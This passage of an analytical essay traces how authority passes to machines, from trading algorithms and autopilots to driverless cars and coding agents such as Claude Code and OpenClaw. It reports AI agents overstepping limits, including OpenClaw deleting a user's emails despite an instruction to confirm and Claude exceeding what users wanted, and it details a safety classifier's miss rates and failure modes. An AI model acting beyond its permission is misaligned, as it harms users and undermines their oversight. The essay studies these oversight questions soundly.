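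Nobody could have approved 1,500 orders a second, but Knight's staff had a chance to stop the router before it started trading. An internal system had sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. A program could have made that comparison as fast as the router sent orders.

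Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire a consultant to review its controls. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and it later merged with Getco. Getco was a high-frequency trading firm, so the failure moved Knight's business from one set of algorithms to another.

Apart from the 1988 restriction and the ban on unchecked access, these rules limited what algorithms could do but left them free to act within those limits. Later proposals were similar. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) reports that the SEC was then planning to require unregistered high-frequency firms to register. The agency's view of the technology helps explain this restraint. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits algorithms with improving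 many aspects of markets in normal conditions, but notes evidence that some kinds can make periods of stress worse.

Competition probably matters as much. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force had operational control of the Army's batteries and could restrict all of them at once. But a trading firm that restored human approval alone would lose to the firms that hadn't, so approval could return only through a rule that bound every firm.

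### Investors who hand over their money

Private investors are closer to the usual case of visible success, because they see a fund's past returns before deciding whether to let its manager choose investments for them. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, found that American investors put disproportionately more money into funds that had just done very well, but didn't withdraw it to the same extent from funds that had done badly. The response to high returns was strongest among funds that put more effort into marketing, which suggests that investors had to notice the returns to respond to them.

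In the memory test, one failure lowered trust about three times as much as one success raised it. Fund investors seem to react more strongly to good results than to bad ones, perhaps because selling takes effort and means admitting a mistake. If people treat machines the way these investors treat fund managers, a machine given authority after a good year may keep it through several bad ones.

Chasing returns is a poor way to find skilled managers. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 of them would beat it five years in a row by luck alone. Most managers in Sirri and Tufano's study were also people rather than algorithms. When investors move money from one fund to another, they change who makes the decisions but don't necessarily delegate more.

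In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2022), Germann and Merkle had participants tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. Unlike the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' work, they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the manager after poor results. They also could not separate skill from luck, so a lucky algorithm could attract as much money as a skilled one.

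People have even invested in trading programs that didn't exist. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, told customers that its automated program was trading currencies profitably for them. In 2022 the American derivatives regulator accused it of taking bitcoin worth more than $1.7 billion and inventing its trading results.

Language models have since competed in public trading contests. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives without a human approving the trades. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

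Those results are weak evidence of skill. If six traders with no skill each had an even chance of making a profit, two or more would finish ahead 89% of the time. The contest lasted less than three weeks, and the models could trade with borrowed money, which magnifies both lucky gains and unlucky losses. Developers have since replaced all six models, so neither the wins nor the losses are a good guide to current systems.

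Products for small investors at first left more control with the customer. In March 2025, the American broker Robinhood announced Cortex, an assistant presented as a tool for analysing shares and finding possible trades, with the customer still placing the order. To find out whether a contest like Alpha Arena changes how much control customers keep, a broker would need to count the accounts in which an agent may trade without approval, before and after the contest. Deposits would be a poor measure because they also rise when the market does.

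## Authority granted in stages: autopilots in aircraft and cars

Regulators grant authority to aircraft autopilots through certification. An airline that wants its aircraft to land themselves in fog first needs a regulator's permission, which requires evidence about the aircraft, the crews and the airport. Car owners often hand over more of the driving to a partly automated car without anyone's permission, by looking at a phone instead of the road. In this they are closer to a trading firm, which can drop human approval as soon as it thinks the change will pay.

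### From a stunt to landing in fog

On 18 June 1914, at a safety competition on the Seine near Paris, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry piloted a flying boat past the judges with both hands in the air. Gyroscopes linked to the controls kept the aircraft level, even when his mechanic climbed out onto a wing. Sperry won the prize, but airlines didn't use autopilots routinely until the 1930s.

There were hardly any airlines in 1914, and the First World War began weeks later, which explains some of that delay without any lack of trust. Automatic landing is a better test of trust, because a pilot has time to correct an autopilot that drifts off course at altitude but may not have time to correct one that errs just above a runway.

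| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1937 | A US Army aircraft makes the first fully automatic landing |
| 1947 | An American transport crosses the Atlantic, including take-off and landing, under automatic control |
| 1965 | A British Trident makes an automatic touchdown with airline passengers on board |
| 1968 | The French Caravelle becomes the first airliner certified to land automatically in thick fog |

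It took 28 years to get from the first automatic landing to one with airline passengers, and 31 to get to the certificate. Engineers needed more accurate radio beams and a way to show that the system was safe enough. British authorities wanted it to cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. To show that by counting accidents, an airline would need about 30 million landings without a fatal accident caused by the system.

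The Trident's designers used three control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 landings. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail in the same landing about three times in 100 million, which meets the requirement. About 30,000 landings without a failure would be enough to support the figure for a single channel. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a design error common to all three channels could make them fail together.

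Regulators then divided low-visibility landings into categories. Each has a decision height, at which the pilot must see the runway or its lights or abandon the landing, and a minimum distance the pilot must be able to see along the runway. The last column assumes a typical descent of 700 feet a minute.

| Category | Lowest decision height | Lowest visibility | Time from that height to the ground |
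|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 m | 17 seconds |
| II | 100 feet | 300 m | 9 seconds |
| IIIA | Under 100 feet, or none | 175 m | Under 9 seconds |
| IIIB | Under 50 feet, or none | 50 m | Under 4 seconds |

Pilots usually land by hand in Category I and generally rely on the automatic system in Category III. With each step down the table, they have less time to check where the system has brought the aircraft.

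Both the aircraft and the airline need approval. Under European guidance from 2012, an airline new to these operations had to fly an aircraft type in Category I conditions for six months before starting Category II or IIIA. It then needed another six months before starting IIIB. It also had to complete a trial of 30 landings, or 100 if the decision height was under 50 feet. The trial checked whether the airline's crews and mechanics could use a system whose safety case rested on other evidence. It couldn't establish that the system was safe, because even 100 landings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

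### Two engines over an ocean

The rules for extended twin-engine operations, in which two-engined airliners fly far from an airport, tie permission even more closely to an operating record. Engines don't make decisions, so this isn't strictly delegated authority, but the regulator faces the same problem of how far to rely on a machine.

From 1953 an American rule kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let TWA fly its Boeing 767s up to 90 minutes away, and soon after, 120. Guidance issued in 1988 allowed 180 minutes, normally after a year of experience at 120.

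The engines' worldwide shutdown rate also had to meet a target, which was no more than about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute permission and 0.02 for the 180-minute one. At the first rate, an aircraft that has lost one engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the other during a two-hour diversion. At the second rate, the chance is lower, about 1 in 17,000, even though the diversion lasts three hours.

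The FAA then let Boeing's 777 skip the stages. In 1995 it approved the aircraft to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before the 777 had carried any paying passengers, based on its design and a test programme that included 1,000 simulated airline flights. The 767 had needed years in service to get the same approval. Regulators were probably willing to accept tests in place of a service record because of what they had learned from older aircraft, so a later machine of the same kind can get authority much faster than the first.

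The FAA has also shortened the limit. In April 2018, after airlines found cracked compressor blades in some Rolls-Royce engines, it cut the limit for the affected Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140. The aircraft kept flying, but on routes closer to airports.

### The F-16 that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts unless the pilot overrides it, so it also acts when the pilot has lost consciousness.

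Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, date the development of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to 1983 or earlier and describe "fierce resistance" from pilots. According to Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, the Air Force brought it into the fleet in September 2014, more than thirty years later. The first save credited to it, of an F-16 over Syria, became public in February 2015.

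For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 15 test pilots before Auto-GCAS entered service. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash, and combat equipment often got funding ahead of safety equipment. The programme's supporters therefore also presented Auto-GCAS as a way to improve combat performance.

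Pilots particularly dislike a machine that takes over when it doesn't need to. To find the right threshold for taking over, test pilots flew towards terrain and rated how anxious they felt at different times before impact. The engineers settled on 1.5 seconds, by which point a pilot would already have pulled up. The system therefore has very little authority, since it acts only when the pilot has failed to do something almost any pilot would want done.

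Before pilots had any experience of the system, its reputation influenced how much they trusted it. They trusted it more if they respected the engineers, or if another pilot had introduced it to them. A rumour that it didn't work came from a crash of an aircraft that didn't have it installed. With experience, the pilots' trust rose from well below their own judgement of the system's capability to slightly below it.

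These pilots had helped to develop the system, so they probably viewed it more favourably than most pilots. The follow-up study that Lachance describes was done in squadrons using the system. In its first-year results, published by Ho and colleagues in 2017, pilots named documented saves as one reason for trusting Auto-GCAS and also mentioned that it gave fewer false alarms than earlier warning systems.

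The saves came after the original grant of authority, so they can't explain it, but they may have helped to spread the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system rescued an unconscious pilot on a training flight, bringing the number of pilots saved to four. In 2019 the programme began adding it to the F-35, seven years ahead of the original plan. This looks like a change in timing, since the F-35 was going to get the system anyway. But the software was also mature by then, which would have made an early start easier even without the publicity.

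Some pilots may also rely on the system in ways its designers didn't intend. Three of the 15 test pilots said having it would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about whether symbols showing how close the aircraft was to an automatic pull-up should be on by default, partly because a pilot could use them to fly nearer the ground.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

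Airliners still have two pilots, which suggests that a long record of success may not be enough to remove one. A long-distance crew in the 1950s could include two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better equipment replaced all but the pilots. The flight engineer's job lasted longest of the three, until a presidential task force in 1981 accepted two-person crews for the new American jets over the objections of pilots' unions.

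The reductions stopped there. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, as a step towards single-pilot airliners. Unions, which have jobs to protect, oppose both ideas. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency doesn't have that interest, but it had similar doubts. A 2025 study for the agency concluded that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise couldn't be shown to be as safe as two.

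The autopilot's record is weak evidence on this question because two pilots were on board throughout. They caught some of its errors and each other's, and if one fell ill, the other could land. Suppose a pilot flying alone became incapacitated once in a million flights. With about 35 million airline flights a year, a machine would have to finish 35 flights a year by itself. If it succeeded 99% of the time, the world would lose an airliner about every three years from this cause alone. Decades of normal flights provide little evidence about whether a machine could succeed at least that often.

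In small aircraft, by contrast, a machine can take over completely in an emergency. In 2020 the FAA certified a system from Garmin, an avionics company, that can choose an airport and land by itself if the pilot can't. These aircraft often carry only one pilot, so the system adds a backup, whereas in an airliner similar technology would be a reason to remove a pilot. Pilots and regulators seem to accept a great deal of machine authority when it begins only after the humans can no longer fly the plane.

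### Drivers who take their hands off the wheel

Partial automation steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten people who drove a Volvo with such a system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

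A later study followed 29 Volvo drivers in three groups for a month and found a less uniform pattern. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, with little change. Apparently some people give the car this authority over several weeks, while others do so on the first day.

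*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people during their first month with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. If the car detected no pressure on the steering wheel, it reminded the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver ignored the reminders, the car eventually slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

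| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time taken to put a hand back | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders. Around the reminders that didn't escalate, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers responded no faster than before, and they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. A manager who looked only at the escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more careful.

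The sample was small (14 drivers, 12 of them men), and the researchers analysed only the moments around reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Still, this is direct evidence that authority moved to a machine in practice while the formal rule, to keep hands on the wheel, stayed the same.

No public success prompted the change. The drivers had each watched the car drive without incident for about 870 miles on average, which is very little evidence that it was safe. The human drivers in Waymo's safety comparison have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A system ten times as dangerous would cover 870 miles without an injury crash about 97% of the time, and the driver's corrections would make its record look even better.

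The design of the system also affects how much authority drivers hand over. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users. Of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, 53% were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for the system from Nissan and Infiniti. Owners choose their cars, so the design may not explain the whole difference. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations.

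### Tesla's owners and Waymo's map

Tesla has kept the owner responsible while its software has taken over more of the driving. Because a person is formally supervising, the company can send a new version to a very large number of cars without a regulator approving each new ability. Tesla has both raised and lowered the amount of attention it requires. In December 2023 it recalled about two million American cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, after the safety regulator found them inadequate. In 2024 it relaxed the steering-wheel check for Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system, when the cabin camera could see the driver's eyes. In December 2025 chief executive Elon Musk said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic, although most American states ban texting at the wheel.

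Waymo removes the driver completely, but only in certain places. In October 2018, California gave it the state's first permit for driverless testing, which covered highways with limits of up to 65 miles per hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The public couldn't ride on freeways until November 2025, seven years later. CBS News reports that on 21 November 2025 California greatly enlarged the area where Waymo may operate. Waymo didn't announce when service would reach the new areas.

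Waymo's ridership appears to have grown without an obvious jump, based on only three figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Fortune reported more than half a million in November 2026. Weekly rides rose by an average of about 10,000 each month in the first period and at least 13,000 in the second, but percentage growth slowed sharply.

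Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023. EVMagz reported a total of 96 million by June 2025, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported 127 million by September, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, reported 170.7 million by December. Waymo then reported more than 220 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June. The table leaves out Atlanta because the March total was the first to include it.

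| Quarter | Driverless miles added, without Atlanta |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 31 million |
| October to December 2025 | 44 million |
| January to March 2026 | about 44 million |
| April to June 2026 | about 48 million |

The largest increase in miles came in the quarter when freeways opened to the cars, but the cars could use freeways for only part of that quarter. Growth was small in the next quarter, when they could use freeways throughout. Miles measure how much people use the cars, so the total may not reflect it when the cars gain or lose a permission. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and still drove more miles that quarter than in any before it.

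### Losing the freeway, and losing everything

Over those 271 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). The independent IIHS study also found a large advantage. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company had problems.

In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of how they handled construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in construction zones during April and May. Waymo had suspended all service in four other cities the day before the freeway withdrawal because of severe weather and problems with flooded roads (SFist, 2026). It began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

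Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and video of the incident spread widely. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California.

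Waymo says the incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV still treated it as a failure, whereas participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments saw a lucky escape as a success. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones repeatedly, which may have made it harder to mistake luck for competence. City rides continued, but according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways.

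Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, lost much more. On 10 August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024.

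The contrast suggests that regulators consider a company's candour as well as harm, because they have little basis for setting a partial limit if they can't trust the company's reports. California didn't extend the withdrawal to Waymo, which it allowed to expand into Los Angeles in March 2024.

### Fear and permission

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

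| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber death | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024, after the Cruise accident | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a crash in California. Fear rose by 10 points between the surveys before and after these deaths, and most of the rise remained nine months later. But fear also rose by 13 points between 2022 and January 2023 without a comparably prominent accident, and it didn't rise after the Cruise accident. These surveys therefore can't establish how much a single accident affects fear.

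People who see the cars every day may respond differently. GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, found that local support for driverless cars rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Between those polls, the Cruise accident happened and Waymo's service expanded greatly, so residents had seen many uneventful rides as well as one serious accident.

Permission didn't closely follow national public opinion. California gave Waymo its first driverless testing permit seven months after the Uber death, when fear was high. The state barred Waymo from freeways when the company's crash record was better than ever. In both cases the regulator was judging a particular company on particular roads, which opinion polls don't measure.

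### Does staging prevent jumps?

When regulators grant permission in stages, formal authority rises in jumps by design. The limit for twin-engined airliners went from 60 minutes to 90 and then 120, and California expanded Waymo's permitted area in one day. The stages change why a jump happens and how large it is. Sperry's flight impressed a crowd but gave the machine no further authority, while a lower engine shutdown rate could get an airline permission to fly another hour over the ocean. Practical use then grows more slowly than permission, because airlines still have to train crews and car operators still have to buy cars.

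Stages also make it easier to take back part of a machine's authority. When a machine has only one large permission, a regulator has to choose between withdrawing everything and doing nothing. With stages, the FAA could shorten a diversion limit, and the DMV could close one type of road to driverless cars. California's 2026 rules also let local emergency officials temporarily keep driverless cars out of an area, according to Sierra Daily News.

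The schedule can speed up, though. The 777 started at the stage the 767 had reached after years of service, and the F-35 got its collision-avoidance system seven years early. If each new machine skips the stages that an earlier one completed, delegation can accelerate even though officials review every step. Skipping stages may be justified when the new machine is similar enough to the old one for the earlier evidence to apply.

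Granting authority in stages does little to limit the authority that users hand over without approval. The Tesla drivers learned on their own how long they could keep their hands off the wheel. Certification can still limit this indirectly by requiring better attention checks, but the drivers adapted to the checks in their cars within a month.

Researchers could test whether publicity influences regulators by comparing how much evidence regulators required, and how long they took to decide, before and after a celebrated success. If approvals came sooner on the same evidence, the success probably sped them up, but better evidence from applicants would justify earlier approval. The comparison would be easier in aviation than in most fields because aviation has unusually good records of such decisions.

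## Experience, defaults and imitation: AI agents at work

Tesla owners gave their cars more authority without asking anyone, and researchers had to install instruments in the cars to find this out. Programmers give AI agents more authority just as informally, but the agents' software records it. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each of these actions.

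A user might stop requiring approval because they have watched the agent work, because the company changed the default (the setting that applies when nobody chooses), or because they heard about somebody else's success. These causes should take effect at different times. The effect of experience should depend on how many sessions each user has had, a new default should take effect on the day the company introduces it, and imitation should follow news of the success.

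### How users change over 750 sessions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The gradual increase fits a slow build-up of trust better than a response to one impressive result.

Some of the increase could occur because people who approve actions automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve everything automatically while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The study's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February had averaged about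 five a day. Such heavy users are unlikely to be typical. Their later sessions also ran on newer models, so part of the apparent effect of experience may be a response to better models.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

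The interruption rate doesn't measure how well users supervise agents. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt often for such reasons and still miss a dangerous command. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

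Anthropic employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they probably had less to correct. These counts are per session rather than per turn, so they don't contradict the rising interruption rate among customers.

In products that other companies build on Claude, people were also less involved in more complex tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people may supervise an agent less closely on the work where it is most likely to go wrong. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

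### Longer turns without jumps

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

If users had extended the agent's authority because each new model impressed them, the figure should have jumped after each launch and levelled off in between. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, but that would spread a jump over a week, not three months. The smooth line is therefore good evidence against sudden jumps at launch, whether from better capability or publicity. It is weaker evidence against slower effects, because a single launch can produce a smooth rise if people take two months to switch to the new model or to hear what it can do.

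Ordinary use hardly changed. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds for months, varying between 40 and 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The growth from 25 to 45 minutes therefore reflects a very small minority of turns. It may show where heavy users are heading, but it would badly overstate how much authority the typical user was handing over.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people also went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody withdraws any authority. For example, experienced and new users might each account for half of all turns, with one in 500 of the experienced users' turns lasting over 45 minutes and none of the new users' turns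 lasting that long. One turn in 1,000 then exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users' share of turns grows to two-thirds, only one turn in 1,500 is that long, and the percentile falls.

The user base was already growing quickly before January, which should have held the figure down then too. So the earlier rise among heavy users is probably real and may be larger than it looks.

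Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". For comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure measures how hard a task is, while the turn data measure how long the agent runs. An even chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments, and that all three companies sell agents. If the overhang exists, however, a visible success could quickly increase delegation without any improvement in the models.

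### A new default

In 2026 Anthropic replaced user approval with a check by a second AI model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the first two dates in this table.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a research preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans start in auto mode |
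| Late October | The same default begins to reach most other Claude apps on those plans |

In auto mode, Claude Code acts unless it is stopped, usually by a classifier. The classifier checks any action with real potential for harm and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

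Many users had already given up much of their control. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. By June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole pieces of work, so they were still willing to make decisions, though apparently not hundreds of small ones.

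Users had been approving nearly all prompts for some time. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. The agent may have been proposing better commands, or users may have been reading them less carefully.

Under the new default, users who had been approving each action gave the agent more formal authority, often without deciding to. Those who had bypassed every check could keep doing so, but Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch to auto mode, and those who agreed gave the agent less authority than before. The classifier also sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A count of auto mode users would combine these increases and decreases in authority.

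It is harder to tell whether the new default caused a lasting increase in delegation or only brought forward one that was already coming. Rules that let commands run without approval were spreading by a percentage point a week, so many users would probably have reached a similar level of delegation within a year anyway. Others might have gone on approving every command indefinitely. The share of users who later switch back to manual approval would help show how much of the increase users wanted.

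Some users had built their own version of auto mode before it came out. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, describes a prototype that approved the most routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. The engineer dropped it when auto mode was released, and now starts agents in the evening and lets them work until morning. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but even they make exceptions. A manager at the health company Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without approval, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. The students who objected when OpenClaw emailed a professor made a similar distinction.

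Vorwerck reports that in auto mode Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is partly by design, since an approval prompt counts as an interruption. The figure was also published a week before the default changed, so it describes people who had chosen auto mode. Still, no effect of experience in the February study is nearly as large.

Anthropic made the change after tests that it had run or commissioned itself, not after a public success. It also had a commercial reason to want the result, because teams that used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic could change the arrangement for all its individual customers on one day, whereas a public demonstration has to persuade them one at a time.

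### Can people catch a bad command?

The main evidence for the new default was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then compared their decisions with the classifier's.

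| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

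The paid testers were working in an unfamiliar project and probably did worse than people would on their own code. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, had a reason to finish quickly, and may not have known which files mattered. But real users see far more prompts than many of these testers did, and the decline over a session suggests that seeing more prompts makes people careless. Knowing they were being evaluated may also have made the testers more careful than usual. Real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier, which seems unlikely for the average user.

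For careful users the comparison is much closer. In Anthropic's test, the launch version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, someone might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has the advantage of knowing what the request meant, which the planted commands didn't test because they were obviously dangerous. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

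Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and if others behave like the Gusto engineer, they keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Some of the difference may therefore come from the riskiness of the work rather than the kind of review.

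The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that still got through. That remainder matters more as people use agents more. In the experiment, the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If auto mode leads people to give agents eight times as much work, and the agents attempt dangerous commands at the same rate, about as many will get through as before.

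### Copying what OpenClaw's users did

OpenClaw is the closest example of a surge in interest that followed a public success and can be dated. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released this open-source agent under another name in November 2025. It attracted little attention until late January 2026, when users began posting accounts of agents that managed their email and calendars or worked through the night. On 29 January, when he announced its current name, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and two million visitors in a week.

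The program and a capable model to run it were both available in November, so neither easily explains the surge two months later. Steinberger's constant improvements to the software may have helped, but the most natural explanation is that people copied what they had seen others do.

However, a star is only a bookmark. Many people who starred OpenClaw probably never installed it, and others probably tried it on a spare computer with nothing important on it. Unlike buying a Bayraktar drone, installing OpenClaw and connecting an email account hands over authority, because the agent can then send messages by itself. To measure the surge in authority, a researcher would need to know how many people connected their accounts, what they let the agent do and whether they were still using it three months later.

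Visible failures soon followed. In February Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described how OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she felt confident enough to connect her real one. That inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction in the process. This fault couldn't have appeared in the test inbox. The same month, Wired reported that Meta and other technology companies had restricted their employees' use of OpenClaw over security fears. The publicity that attracted individual users had also alerted the people who set company rules.

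Other agents spread in the same months. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. This figure measures how widely people use agents rather than how much authority they give them, and better models, lower prices and publicity could each have contributed to the increase.

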